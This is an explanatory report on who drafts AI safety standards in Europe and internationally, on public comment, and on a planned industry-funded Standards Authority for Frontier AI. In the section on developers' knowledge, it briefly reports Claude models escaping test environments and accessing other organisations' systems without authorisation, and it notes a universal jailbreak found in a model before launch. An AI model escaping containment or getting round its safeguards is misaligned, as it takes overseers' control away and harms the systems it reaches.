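# AI developers in the writing of AI standards, and what public comment can do about it

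## How AI standards are written and where the public can comment

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised group agrees on requirements or methods for a product, service or process. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the strength of bicycle helmets, and since the late 2010s committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence. Most standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts refer to them and regulators use them, so they largely determine which AI systems count as "safe" or "compatible" in practice. Some of the people who write AI standards work for AI developers, the companies that build and sell AI models and systems. Everyone else mostly has to rely on public comment, a period in which anyone may send written views on a draft or a question before a decision is made.

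A safety standard is meant to reduce the harm AI systems do, and covers their testing, management, security or reporting. For example, EN 18286, a European standard from July 2026, describes the quality management system (the procedures, responsibilities and checks) that a company should run if it provides AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing. An interoperability standard lets systems from different makers exchange data or act on each other's requests. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024, does this for AI assistants. The owner of a database builds one connector, and any assistant that follows the protocol can use it.

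The difference between interoperability and safety standards matters for public comment. When an interoperability standard fails, systems don't connect, so their makers notice and have a strong reason to fix it. A weak safety standard can remain in place for years because the people it fails to protect are mostly not the people who apply it.

### Who drafts

The members of the formal standards bodies, ISO and IEC worldwide and CEN and CENELEC in Europe, are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany. Companies have no seat of their own, and their employees take part when a national body appoints them as experts. ISO and IEC draft AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC do so in a joint committee, JTC 21. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, SC 42 had published 44 documents and was developing 48 as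 of July 2026, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35.

Open technical communities and consortia wrote most of the standards behind the internet and the web. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, anyone can join a mailing list, propose text and object to other people's. Instead of holding a formal vote, the chair of a group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus". The World Wide Web Consortium has paying member organisations, but it publishes its drafts for anyone to comment on. Taking part in either is easier for people whose employers pay for their time.

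Government agencies write guidance too. The best-known AI example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST first published a list of questions that anyone could answer, called a request for information, and then released drafts for comment. Agency staff wrote the text and decided what went into it. Outsiders could comment as often as they liked but had no vote.

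Companies also set up their own bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes reports on safety practices for the most capable models. Its member firms pay for it, and it has no general duty to consult anyone else. Its reports are not formal standards, but a formal committee can later adopt their wording.

### One standard from request to publication

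EN 18286 is a good example because it is the first standard for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to go through every stage of the process. The table lists the rights at each stage. The table's "Annex III organisations" are four EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

| Stage | Who writes | Who votes or decides | Who may only comment |
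|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The European Commission | The Commission, after a committee of member states gives its opinion; CEN and CENELEC may refuse | The Annex III organisations and other bodies that the Commission consults |
| Working draft | Experts in JTC 21, including some from the Annex III organisations | The experts, by consensus | Commission officials, who attend without a vote |
| Public enquiry | Nobody; the draft stands still | Each national standards body settles its country's position | Anyone, through a national standards body |
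| Comment resolution | The experts in JTC 21 | The same experts, who accept, amend or reject each comment | Nobody new |
| Formal vote | Nobody; the text is final | The national members of CEN and CENELEC | Nobody |
| Citation in EU law | Nobody | The Commission | Nobody, though member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards |

The proposal that began the process was an order from a public authority. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and replaced that request two years later with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law). It leaves the technical content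 to the committee and obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

A working group of JTC 21 then wrote the draft in private. CEN and CENELEC's rules say that working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in the work, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. People outside the participating organisations therefore had no text to read. The work did include groups from outside industry. The organisation for small firms chaired the working group, and the consumer group ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

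Two events in this closed period shaped the work that followed. First, the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, to be unsuitable. Adopting it would have saved a lot of work, but it differed fundamentally from the AI Act in its concept of "risk" and in the purpose of its management system, so JTC 21 wrote its own text. Second, in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The review worked like a comment round open only to those officials, held eight months before the public enquiry, when the drafters could still make large changes.

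The enquiry draft, listed as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated October 2025. It already had its scope, definitions, ten numbered clauses and five annexes, and was over fifty pages long. Anyone could comment at this stage, but not directly to the drafters. CEN and CENELEC run the public enquiry through the national bodies, which each set their own comment period. In Germany, DIN (2026) took comments from 20 February to 20 April 2026 and offered the draft for sale from €149.80.

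A comment also has to go through the national body. In slides sent to member states as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21's secretariat asks national bodies to make sure that their comments "reflect national consensus and are of high quality". This is reasonable for a committee with too much to read, but it means that a single charity or researcher may have to persuade a national committee, whose members can include companies, before their objection reaches JTC 21.

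In the next step, comment resolution, the drafters accept, amend or reject each comment and record why. There was little time to do this for German comments on EN 18286, because the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, fifty-two days after DIN's deadline. For a German comment to change anything, the sorting, redrafting and ballot all had to fit into those fifty-two days, unless the drafters received the comment early.

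The members of CEN and CENELEC, the national bodies of 34 countries, approved the text. They must then make it a national standard without changing it, so a country that disliked a clause cannot weaken it in its own version. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July, and the Estonian edition, listed by EVS (2026), took effect on 3 August.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

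At that point EN 18286 still had no special legal status. It gained that status through a method the EU has used for product safety since 1985. The legislator writes "essential requirements" in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act, for instance, requires a quality management system but doesn't spell out every procedure in it.

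Once a harmonised standard exists, the Commission checks it against the law and against its own request. For example, it checks whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another laboratory could repeat the tests. It is not allowed to rewrite the technical content. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

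A company may ignore the standard and comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its own methods satisfy the Act, which costs money and leaves it unsure whether they do. Most firms will presumably follow the standard instead, so the exact wording of a "voluntary" clause is worth contesting. If the clause requires less than the legislator intended and the Commission cites it anyway, a company that meets the weaker clause still gets the presumption of conformity.

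The presumption for EN 18286 dates from 14 October 2026, when a Commission decision citing the standard appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation. It covers only the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act, which the standard supports. A company that follows the standard fully still gains no presumption about the accuracy of its system, the quality of its data or the human oversight of its decisions.

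### Where the AI Act standards stand at the end of 2026

The other standards are late. The first request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The second, from June 2025, gave them until 31 August 2025, and they missed that as well. (The JTC 21 slides give the new deadline as August 2026, but the decision gives it as 2025.) As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author keeps up to date. In July, the drafts still open included those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets and bias. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

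In the slides, JTC 21 explains the delay by saying that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. These reasons are plausible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards among its reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

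The new dates give companies time to prepare, but each month of postponement also lets more systems onto the market under the old terms. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A slow committee therefore affects how many systems are exempt, whatever it ends up writing, and anyone who asks for a longer comment period has to consider that.

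None of these standards covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any for them by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The European standard that would matter most for the companies with the most capable models therefore has no drafting committee yet, so people who want a say in it could still take part from the start.

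For the standards already in progress, that chance has gone. Replying to a complaint, the European Commission defends industry's central role in drafting them, arguing that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. It also resisted a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those would exclude every company that provides AI systems. These are reasonable points, and a committee with no one from industry could easily write tests that nobody can run. But firms still help write the rules that will bind them, and the Commission says any other stakeholder can object through the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, shows that the complaint persists.

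Public comments on a finished draft can fix an ambiguous sentence or a test that doesn't work, but it is much less clear whether they can restore a requirement the drafters left out two years earlier, or reopen a definition that ten clauses now depend on. If developers help write the draft, what can comments this late still correct?

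## Finding out who sits on a drafting committee

How much a late comment has to correct depends on who wrote the draft, and it is hard to find out who drafts AI standards. JTC 21 publishes no list of its members, and the public figures on SC 42, its international counterpart, are mostly totals. Outsiders must rely on a few national membership lists, LinkedIn profiles, official replies to questions, one sentence about an internal survey, and the names of chairs and editors. Some of these sources seem to contradict each other, possibly in part because they classify consultants differently.

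### Membership lists

The simplest method is to ask, but JTC 21's secretariat did not reply to a request for a list of participants, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that CEN and CENELEC keep such a list on an online platform, along with minutes showing who attended each meeting. It says that data protection and copyright prevent wider sharing, but that anyone can register with their national standards body, ask to take part, and then read the list and the minutes.

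Joining helps less than this suggests. The list gives only the national body that appointed each expert and no other affiliation, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. If Ireland appointed a Microsoft engineer and a university lecturer, the list would show the same affiliation for both. The code of conduct also commits members to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information from outside the official minutes, unless those people consent. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that they couldn't even discuss who was on the committee because the rules were so broad.

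National committees are a better place to start. Each country settles its position in a "mirror committee" that follows the European work, and a few national bodies publish lists of their committees' members. The company shares in the table come from *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for the report. The other figures come from the report itself.

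| Mirror committee | Company share | Civil society | Academics and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 56% | 4% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 2 of 89 members | About one in five |
| Netherlands | 58% (30 of 52 members) | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee | Not given |

These are probably the most reliable figures on who shapes European AI standards, because anyone with the same lists can repeat the count. But they cover only three of the 34 voting countries, and those three may differ from countries that keep their lists private. The British share is "over half" in the report but 50% in the press release, and neither document makes clear whether consultants count as company representatives.

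Listed experts also don't always do the work. The *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, kept by India's standards body, BIS, records whether each person had replied to BIS. Of the first four experts listed for the group on foundational standards, two had announced that they would contribute to a standard and then stopped responding. One of them had since left the organisation he was listed under.

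Some standards bodies outside AI make it much easier to find out who sits on a committee. AARST (2026), a US organisation that writes standards on radon in buildings, provides on request each committee member's name, affiliation, any sponsors, and the interest group they count towards. The rule explicitly includes consultants and allows for members affiliated with an organisation that isn't their employer. A body that drafts AI standards could collect the same information on its registration form.

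### Online profiles

Corporate Europe Observatory had no list from the secretariat, so it made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users clearly described as involved, and found a few more through speaker biographies and similar pages. It found 143 people in total, including 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The report doesn't say who the other 29 are.

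The group acknowledges that it couldn't confirm every membership and that its list is incomplete, because the Commission had told it of more than 200 registered experts. The missing people could greatly change the companies' share of seats. Suppose there were exactly 200 experts, including all 143 people on the list. Companies would hold 27% of the seats if none of the other 57 worked for a company, and 56% if all of them did.

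Corporate Europe Observatory seems too generous to its own method when it sees no reason to assume that some kinds of members report their membership more than others. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act gains from advertising a seat on the committee that writes its standards, while a civil servant gains very little, so LinkedIn may well overstate the share of consultants.

"Company" is also a much wider category than "AI developer". More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields including medical devices and telecoms, and most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US firms, including four from Microsoft, four from IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Huawei had four. The report names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

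A firm that builds AI into medical devices must also follow the AI Act, so it has its own reasons to want easy standards. But 13 of the 143 people is 9%, and the report's claim that the biggest technology companies dominate the process depends far more on its interviews than on this count.

People dropped some of the caveats when they repeated the numbers. The press release says at one point that only 9% of JTC 21's members come from civil society, but the figure is 9% of the members the group could find. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, an academic conference paper, says in its abstract that over half of the committee's members represent corporate interests, and doesn't mention that counting the missing members could change that majority.

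### Requests for documents

EU law gives the public a right to ask for documents that EU institutions hold. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used that right to ask the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. In August the Commission replied that the department in charge didn't receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations.

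Yet the European Commission says five officials in the responsible unit can log in to the platform where the committee keeps its documents. The platform belongs to CEN and ISO, so the Commission apparently doesn't consider itself to hold the documents its officials can read there. The group didn't ask for an internal review of this answer, though it could have. It had already complained to the European Ombudsman in July, before the answer came. The Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to push for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

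A successful argument about who holds the minutes might still not have led to their release. The European Commission says it would have to refuse anyway, because releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards.

A request for papers that the Commission clearly holds is more likely to succeed. These include the reports that CEN and CENELEC must send it every six months, which cover the involvement of small firms and civil society. The Commission answered one of these reports on 19 June 2025 and acknowledged progress on inclusiveness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter, which is for people who follow JTC 21, adds that readers can request Commission documents online. The Commission can't reply that it never received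 the reports, though they may not contain a head count and officials could still withhold parts of them.

### The members' survey

A committee can survey its own members more reliably than an outsider can count them using LinkedIn. On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which an ETUC representative chairs, launched a questionnaire asking members about their country, gender and skills, the interest they represented, and how much time they spent on the work. The task group put the results on the internal platform in August. In its September newsletter, ETUC promised a synthesis in the next issue, but the November issue didn't contain one, and in December ETUC listed the survey's topics without any figures.

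The Commission can see the results and gave one of them in its reply to the Ombudsman, writing that over half of JTC 21's experts are academics, independents, or people from public authorities or civil society groups. It didn't say how many people had answered or what counts as an "independent". Thirteen months earlier, it had written that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

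The membership may have changed in between. Civil society experts may also have been keener than company experts to fill in a questionnaire about inclusiveness. But classification alone could reverse the finding without a single person joining or leaving. The count of 143 shows how, because the result depends on where the 24 consultants go:

| Consultants count as | Company side | Everyone else |
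|---|---|---|
| Company representatives | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

If the 29 unexplained people belong in "everyone else", that group starts with 65 of the 143 people, seven short of the 72 needed for a majority. Adding seven of the 24 consultants who describe themselves as independent would be enough. There are arguments for either classification, since a self-employed consultant may have no client with a stake in the text, or may be there because a client pays for it.

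This calculation only illustrates the problem. The survey covered a different set of people, and without its data outsiders can't tell how JTC 21's consultants described themselves. Anyone who publishes a share like this should say which group they counted the consultants in, and preferably give the result both ways.

### Measuring the count against a balance rule

Whether 38% or 55% is too much depends on what a balanced committee looks like. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, sets criteria for balance in its Essential Requirements, the rules those bodies follow. No single interest category should make up more than one-third of a committee that deals with safety-related standards, or a majority of any other committee (ANSI, 2021).

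The limits are more of a benchmark than a hard cap. The text introduces both with "historically", the categories depend on the subject of the standard, and ANSI's reviewers may also ask a standards body to show what outreach it did to achieve balance. AARST applies the one-third limit to every committee that writes its standards, but it too says "should".

These criteria are a useful yardstick for JTC 21, although it doesn't have to meet them and its formal votes belong to countries. One-third of 143 is 47.7, so a single category could have at most 47 members. The 54 company representatives exceed this by seven, even if every consultant counts as independent. Companies would exceed the looser limit for other standards only if consultancies were counted with them.

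The result also depends on how the companies are grouped. A committee could reasonably put firms that build AI and firms that buy it into separate categories, since buyers often want stricter tests of what they are sold. If seven of the 54 came from buyers, the remaining 47 from builders would be within the limit. The list is also incomplete. With all 200 members counted, the limit would be 66, and companies would exceed it only if at least 13 of the 57 missing experts came from companies.

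Companies make up far more than one-third of the members on all three national committees, and more than half in France and the Netherlands. On the British committee, their share is given as "50%" in one document and "over half" in another, so it is unclear whether they hold a majority, which would be 45 of the 89 members.

### Chairs, convenors and editors

Some roles carry much more influence than others. A convenor leads a working group and judges when it has reached consensus, and an editor manages the text. Their names are easier to find than those of ordinary members, but often appear without an employer. For example, ISO's page on SC 42 lists ANSI as its secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) adds only "US" after his name, but Corporate Europe Observatory identified him as a vice president of Futurewei,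 a research arm of Huawei.

The group also found convenors in SC 42 from Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had worked at Microsoft for 17 years. It found that seven of the international standards in JTC 21's work programme had a named editor, and six of those editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. This matters in Europe because more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC ones.

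Editing a standard doesn't guarantee that others adopt it, however. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. One expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and JTC 21 eventually wrote EN 18286 instead.

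There is very little information about the ordinary members of SC 42. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plan lists more than 800 experts, about 250 people at each plenary meeting, 25 observer countries, and 40 or 45 voting countries (it gives both numbers). ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), from the parent committee, lists 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts. These totals show the work's geographic reach but not who pays the experts. In ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), Diab said that academics, regulators, ethicists and legal experts had joined the technologists, but he gave no proportions.

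The only head count of ISO participants that Corporate Europe Observatory cites dates from 2004. In that study, industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. The study is much too old to show who writes AI standards. People who worked on both JTC 21 and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international one is far less diverse and consists almost entirely of large technology companies. They may be right, but outsiders can't check this without a list of the committee's members.

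### Hours, clients and votes

Most members of a committee write very little. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, a company with two of the five writers on a committee of a hundred would have 2% of the seats and 40% of the writers. An active civil society expert also counts for more than their one seat, but full-time drafting is easier for someone whose employer pays for it. ISO lists ETUC among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, which gives it access to the committee's documents, but none of the newsletter's contributors could attend the October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person.

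In the same month, the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's standards programme asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed standards. The full working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. ETUC reported that some experts objected and that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. Anyone who wants to know who is writing one of these six standards would need to ask for the membership list of its drafting group.

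A person's employer may also differ from the interest they represent. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, and at JTC 21 meetings only a speaker's name and country are announced. One long-standing expert described people from seven countries giving very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company's expert in one country had defended a comment from a colleague in another. These are anecdotes, and the first is anonymous, but the rules wouldn't prevent either case. Country labels can hide non-profits too. According to ETUC, people from the non-profit SaferAI attended the November 2025 plenary as part of their national delegations.

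The formal vote on a finished standard depends on another group, the members of the national committees. A company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees have regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, so they don't get a vote of their own, but they can choose how hard to argue. Trade unions have fewer people to send. ETUC points out in slides from a CEN and CENELEC seminar (2026) that voting runs through the national bodies and that it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 members. An outsider would need the membership lists of all 34 national committees to find out whose interests lay behind a vote, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained information on three.

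## Deciding what part AI developers play in safety standards

A full list of JTC 21's members would show how many people AI developers had sent, but not how much power those people should have. Someone from a developer can write a standard, vote on it, advise the people who write it, pay for their work, or send in a comment like anyone else. One person often has several of these roles. For example, a company engineer on JTC 21 may draft a clause and later help decide whether to accept an objection to it.

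| Role | Where it exists | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Company employees who edit ISO, IEC and JTC 21 drafts | They know the systems and have paid time to write | They choose the definitions and tests that everyone else must then argue against |
| Voting member | Companies on US committees under ANSI's balance criteria | A text that passes has support from firms that will use it | A large bloc can hold up any clause it dislikes |
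| Expert witness | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted | The drafters get the companies' knowledge and still control the text | A witness can leave out awkward facts |
| Funder | Brokerage firms, whose fees pay for the US regulator FINRA | The body can afford specialists and computing power | The body may hesitate to upset the firms that pay for it |
| Commenter | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Developers have the same formal rights as everyone else | The drafters may discover technical mistakes late |

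Developers can safely write much of an interoperability standard, such as a protocol for AI agents. There are good arguments both for and against letting them write much of a safety standard.

### Why give developers a large part

A model's developers know things about it that outsiders can't easily find out, and usually only they can run it before release. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents too. A committee with nobody from these companies would have had to wait for the announcements before writing a clause to prevent such cases.

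But developers can share this knowledge without writing the standard. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around the model's safeguards) and published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. Both examples come from *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), a commentary by a Berkeley law professor. The companies decided how much access to give, so the need for their knowledge is a better reason to make them disclose it than to have them write the standard.

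Developers are also good at noticing when a test won't work. If a draft requires that an AI agent never access a computer system in unexpected ways, someone has to decide what the agent is expected to do, which of its actions to log, and how to build a test environment that resembles real use. A drafter who has never run such a test will probably get some of this wrong, and two laboratories could get different results for the same model.

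Critics of developer authorship can answer that developers should help measure a risk without deciding how much of it is acceptable. This is a good principle, but it is hard to apply because the choice of how many tests to run also affects how much risk can go undetected. If an agent gets through 100 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.3%. A developer who asks for 100 runs instead of 1,000 may be right about the cost, but the shorter test could miss a failure rate ten times higher. A committee could let developers try out the draft test and report publicly what went wrong, while other people choose the number of runs and the pass mark.

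Speed is a weaker argument for involving companies. They can supply the experienced drafters that JTC 21 was short of, and they may write quickly when they like a standard's direction. But they have a strong reason to slow down one they dislike, as the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests.

Developers are also more likely to adopt a standard they helped write. Gadinis argues that companies usually govern themselves first and that law follows. His examples include Microsoft, which has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019 and, after one such review, refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He also claims that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' system almost intact, which seems too strong given that the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act.

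Still, few developers will use a voluntary standard they hate. This reason for involving them is much weaker once a law or a large customer requires the standard, because they then have to follow it whether or not they wrote it.

### Why keep developers at a distance

Companies may write tests that they already pass or that don't delay a release. Company emails seen by The New York Times suggest that commercial pressure can affect testing even when staff know the risks. According to Duball's summary of that report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, and the testing then lacked appropriate security checks. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

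Developers can reply that one company's accident hurts all of them, through lawsuits, new laws and lost trust, so they want a minimum that even careless rivals must meet. This is plausible, and it would explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight for the standards body they are planning. But companies can all want a minimum and still disagree about how high it should be. If every company has to agree, the one with the weakest practices can refuse any minimum it doesn't already meet.

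Large developers can also gain from a standard that is expensive to follow. If compliance costs every company $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales, but 4% for a firm with $50 million. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US developers in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has his own interests as a competitor, but he was right to ask who gets to write the rules.

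A standard can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms from its most expensive parts. California, for example, requires only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, and the exemption would leave it with fewer requirements to meet. A standard can also be expensive to follow without having strict tests. A duty to write a long report on every model would burden a small firm and might never stop a dangerous release.

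Control over definitions is probably the most important objection, because definitions look harmless and a committee settles them early. For example, if "incident" covers only events that harm somebody outside the company, a developer needn't report a model that broke out of its test environment and did no damage. A member of the public who reads the finished draft may find a good reporting procedure and not notice how few events it covers.

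Engineers can fairly respond that outsiders also write bad definitions, which may cover every software bug or miss a new kind of failure. The best solution may be to publish the definitions before anyone writes the tests, with examples of what they include and exclude, so that both groups can find mistakes while changes are easy to make. Legislators can also define the most important terms themselves. The Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 partly because the AI Act already contained its own concept of risk to compare the standard with.

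These arguments favour using developers as expert witnesses and testers of drafts. Their votes are more useful on whether a method works than on definitions, pass marks or exemptions, which affect their own costs. Their money is acceptable if they can't choose or dismiss the people it pays for. The organisers of a purely voluntary process will have to offer developers more, because developers can leave, and should then at least publish which clauses the developers wrote.

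### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body in which developers would play a much larger part. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July 2026 essay, which called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. He wrote that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, to attract technical talent and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs.

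Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

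The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to follow-up reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. This may be less than Hassabis proposed. He wanted an organisation that would test models itself and so have its own results. A body that only sets testing standards would depend on what developers and their auditors chose to tell it.

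The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Gadinis mentions a related Treasury plan for a "FINRA for AI" that would report to a Treasury official. President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The industry is also divided. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The reports don't give his reasons. Gomez's complaint about a cartel came from a smaller competitor, but Meta is large enough to have been a founder of the body. Bill Gates objected that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

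By early December 2026 the authority had apparently not launched. Its founders hadn't announced a board, a procedure for writing standards or any right for outsiders to comment. People who want such a right should probably ask for it now, because a founding charter is harder to change once members have signed it.

### What FINRA has and the planned body lacks

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded by its member firms, so the comparison is reasonable up to a point. But it operates under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

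| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join | Voluntary; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the founders |
| Board seats | Members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it | Unknown; the companies have considered several well-known figures for chief executive |
| Approval of rules | The SEC must approve most new rules and can amend existing ones | No government approval |
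| Public notice | The SEC publishes proposed rules, and anyone can comment | No known duty to publish drafts or take comments |
| Enforcement | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court | Not announced |

A FINRA rule often has two rounds of comment. FINRA may first publish the idea and invite comments. It then files the text with the SEC and explains the rule's purpose and legal basis. The SEC publishes the filing for anyone to comment on. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or start longer proceedings, which can take up to 240 days in total. Some routine rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

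Without the government layer, outsiders lose the guarantee that they will see a draft. The Standards Authority could promise a comment period and then shorten or skip it when its members were in a hurry. Outsiders also lose a government decision they can challenge in court. Nasdaq, the stock exchange, has to file its rules with the SEC in the same way. Two outside groups sued over the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's rule on the diversity of company boards, and in December 2024 a federal appeals court threw the rule out. A critic of a private AI standard would have no such approval to challenge.

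Enforcement would also be weaker. In November 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA's harshest penalty therefore depends on government supervision, and it is severe because a firm that loses its membership generally can't continue its business. An AI developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models without having to follow the rules, and Meta might never join.

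Competition law is another difficulty. Rivals that agree on when a product may go on sale risk an antitrust case. The SEC's supervision gives the securities industry some protection from such cases. A purely private body might try to avoid them by requiring only reporting and paperwork, with no rule that could delay a release.

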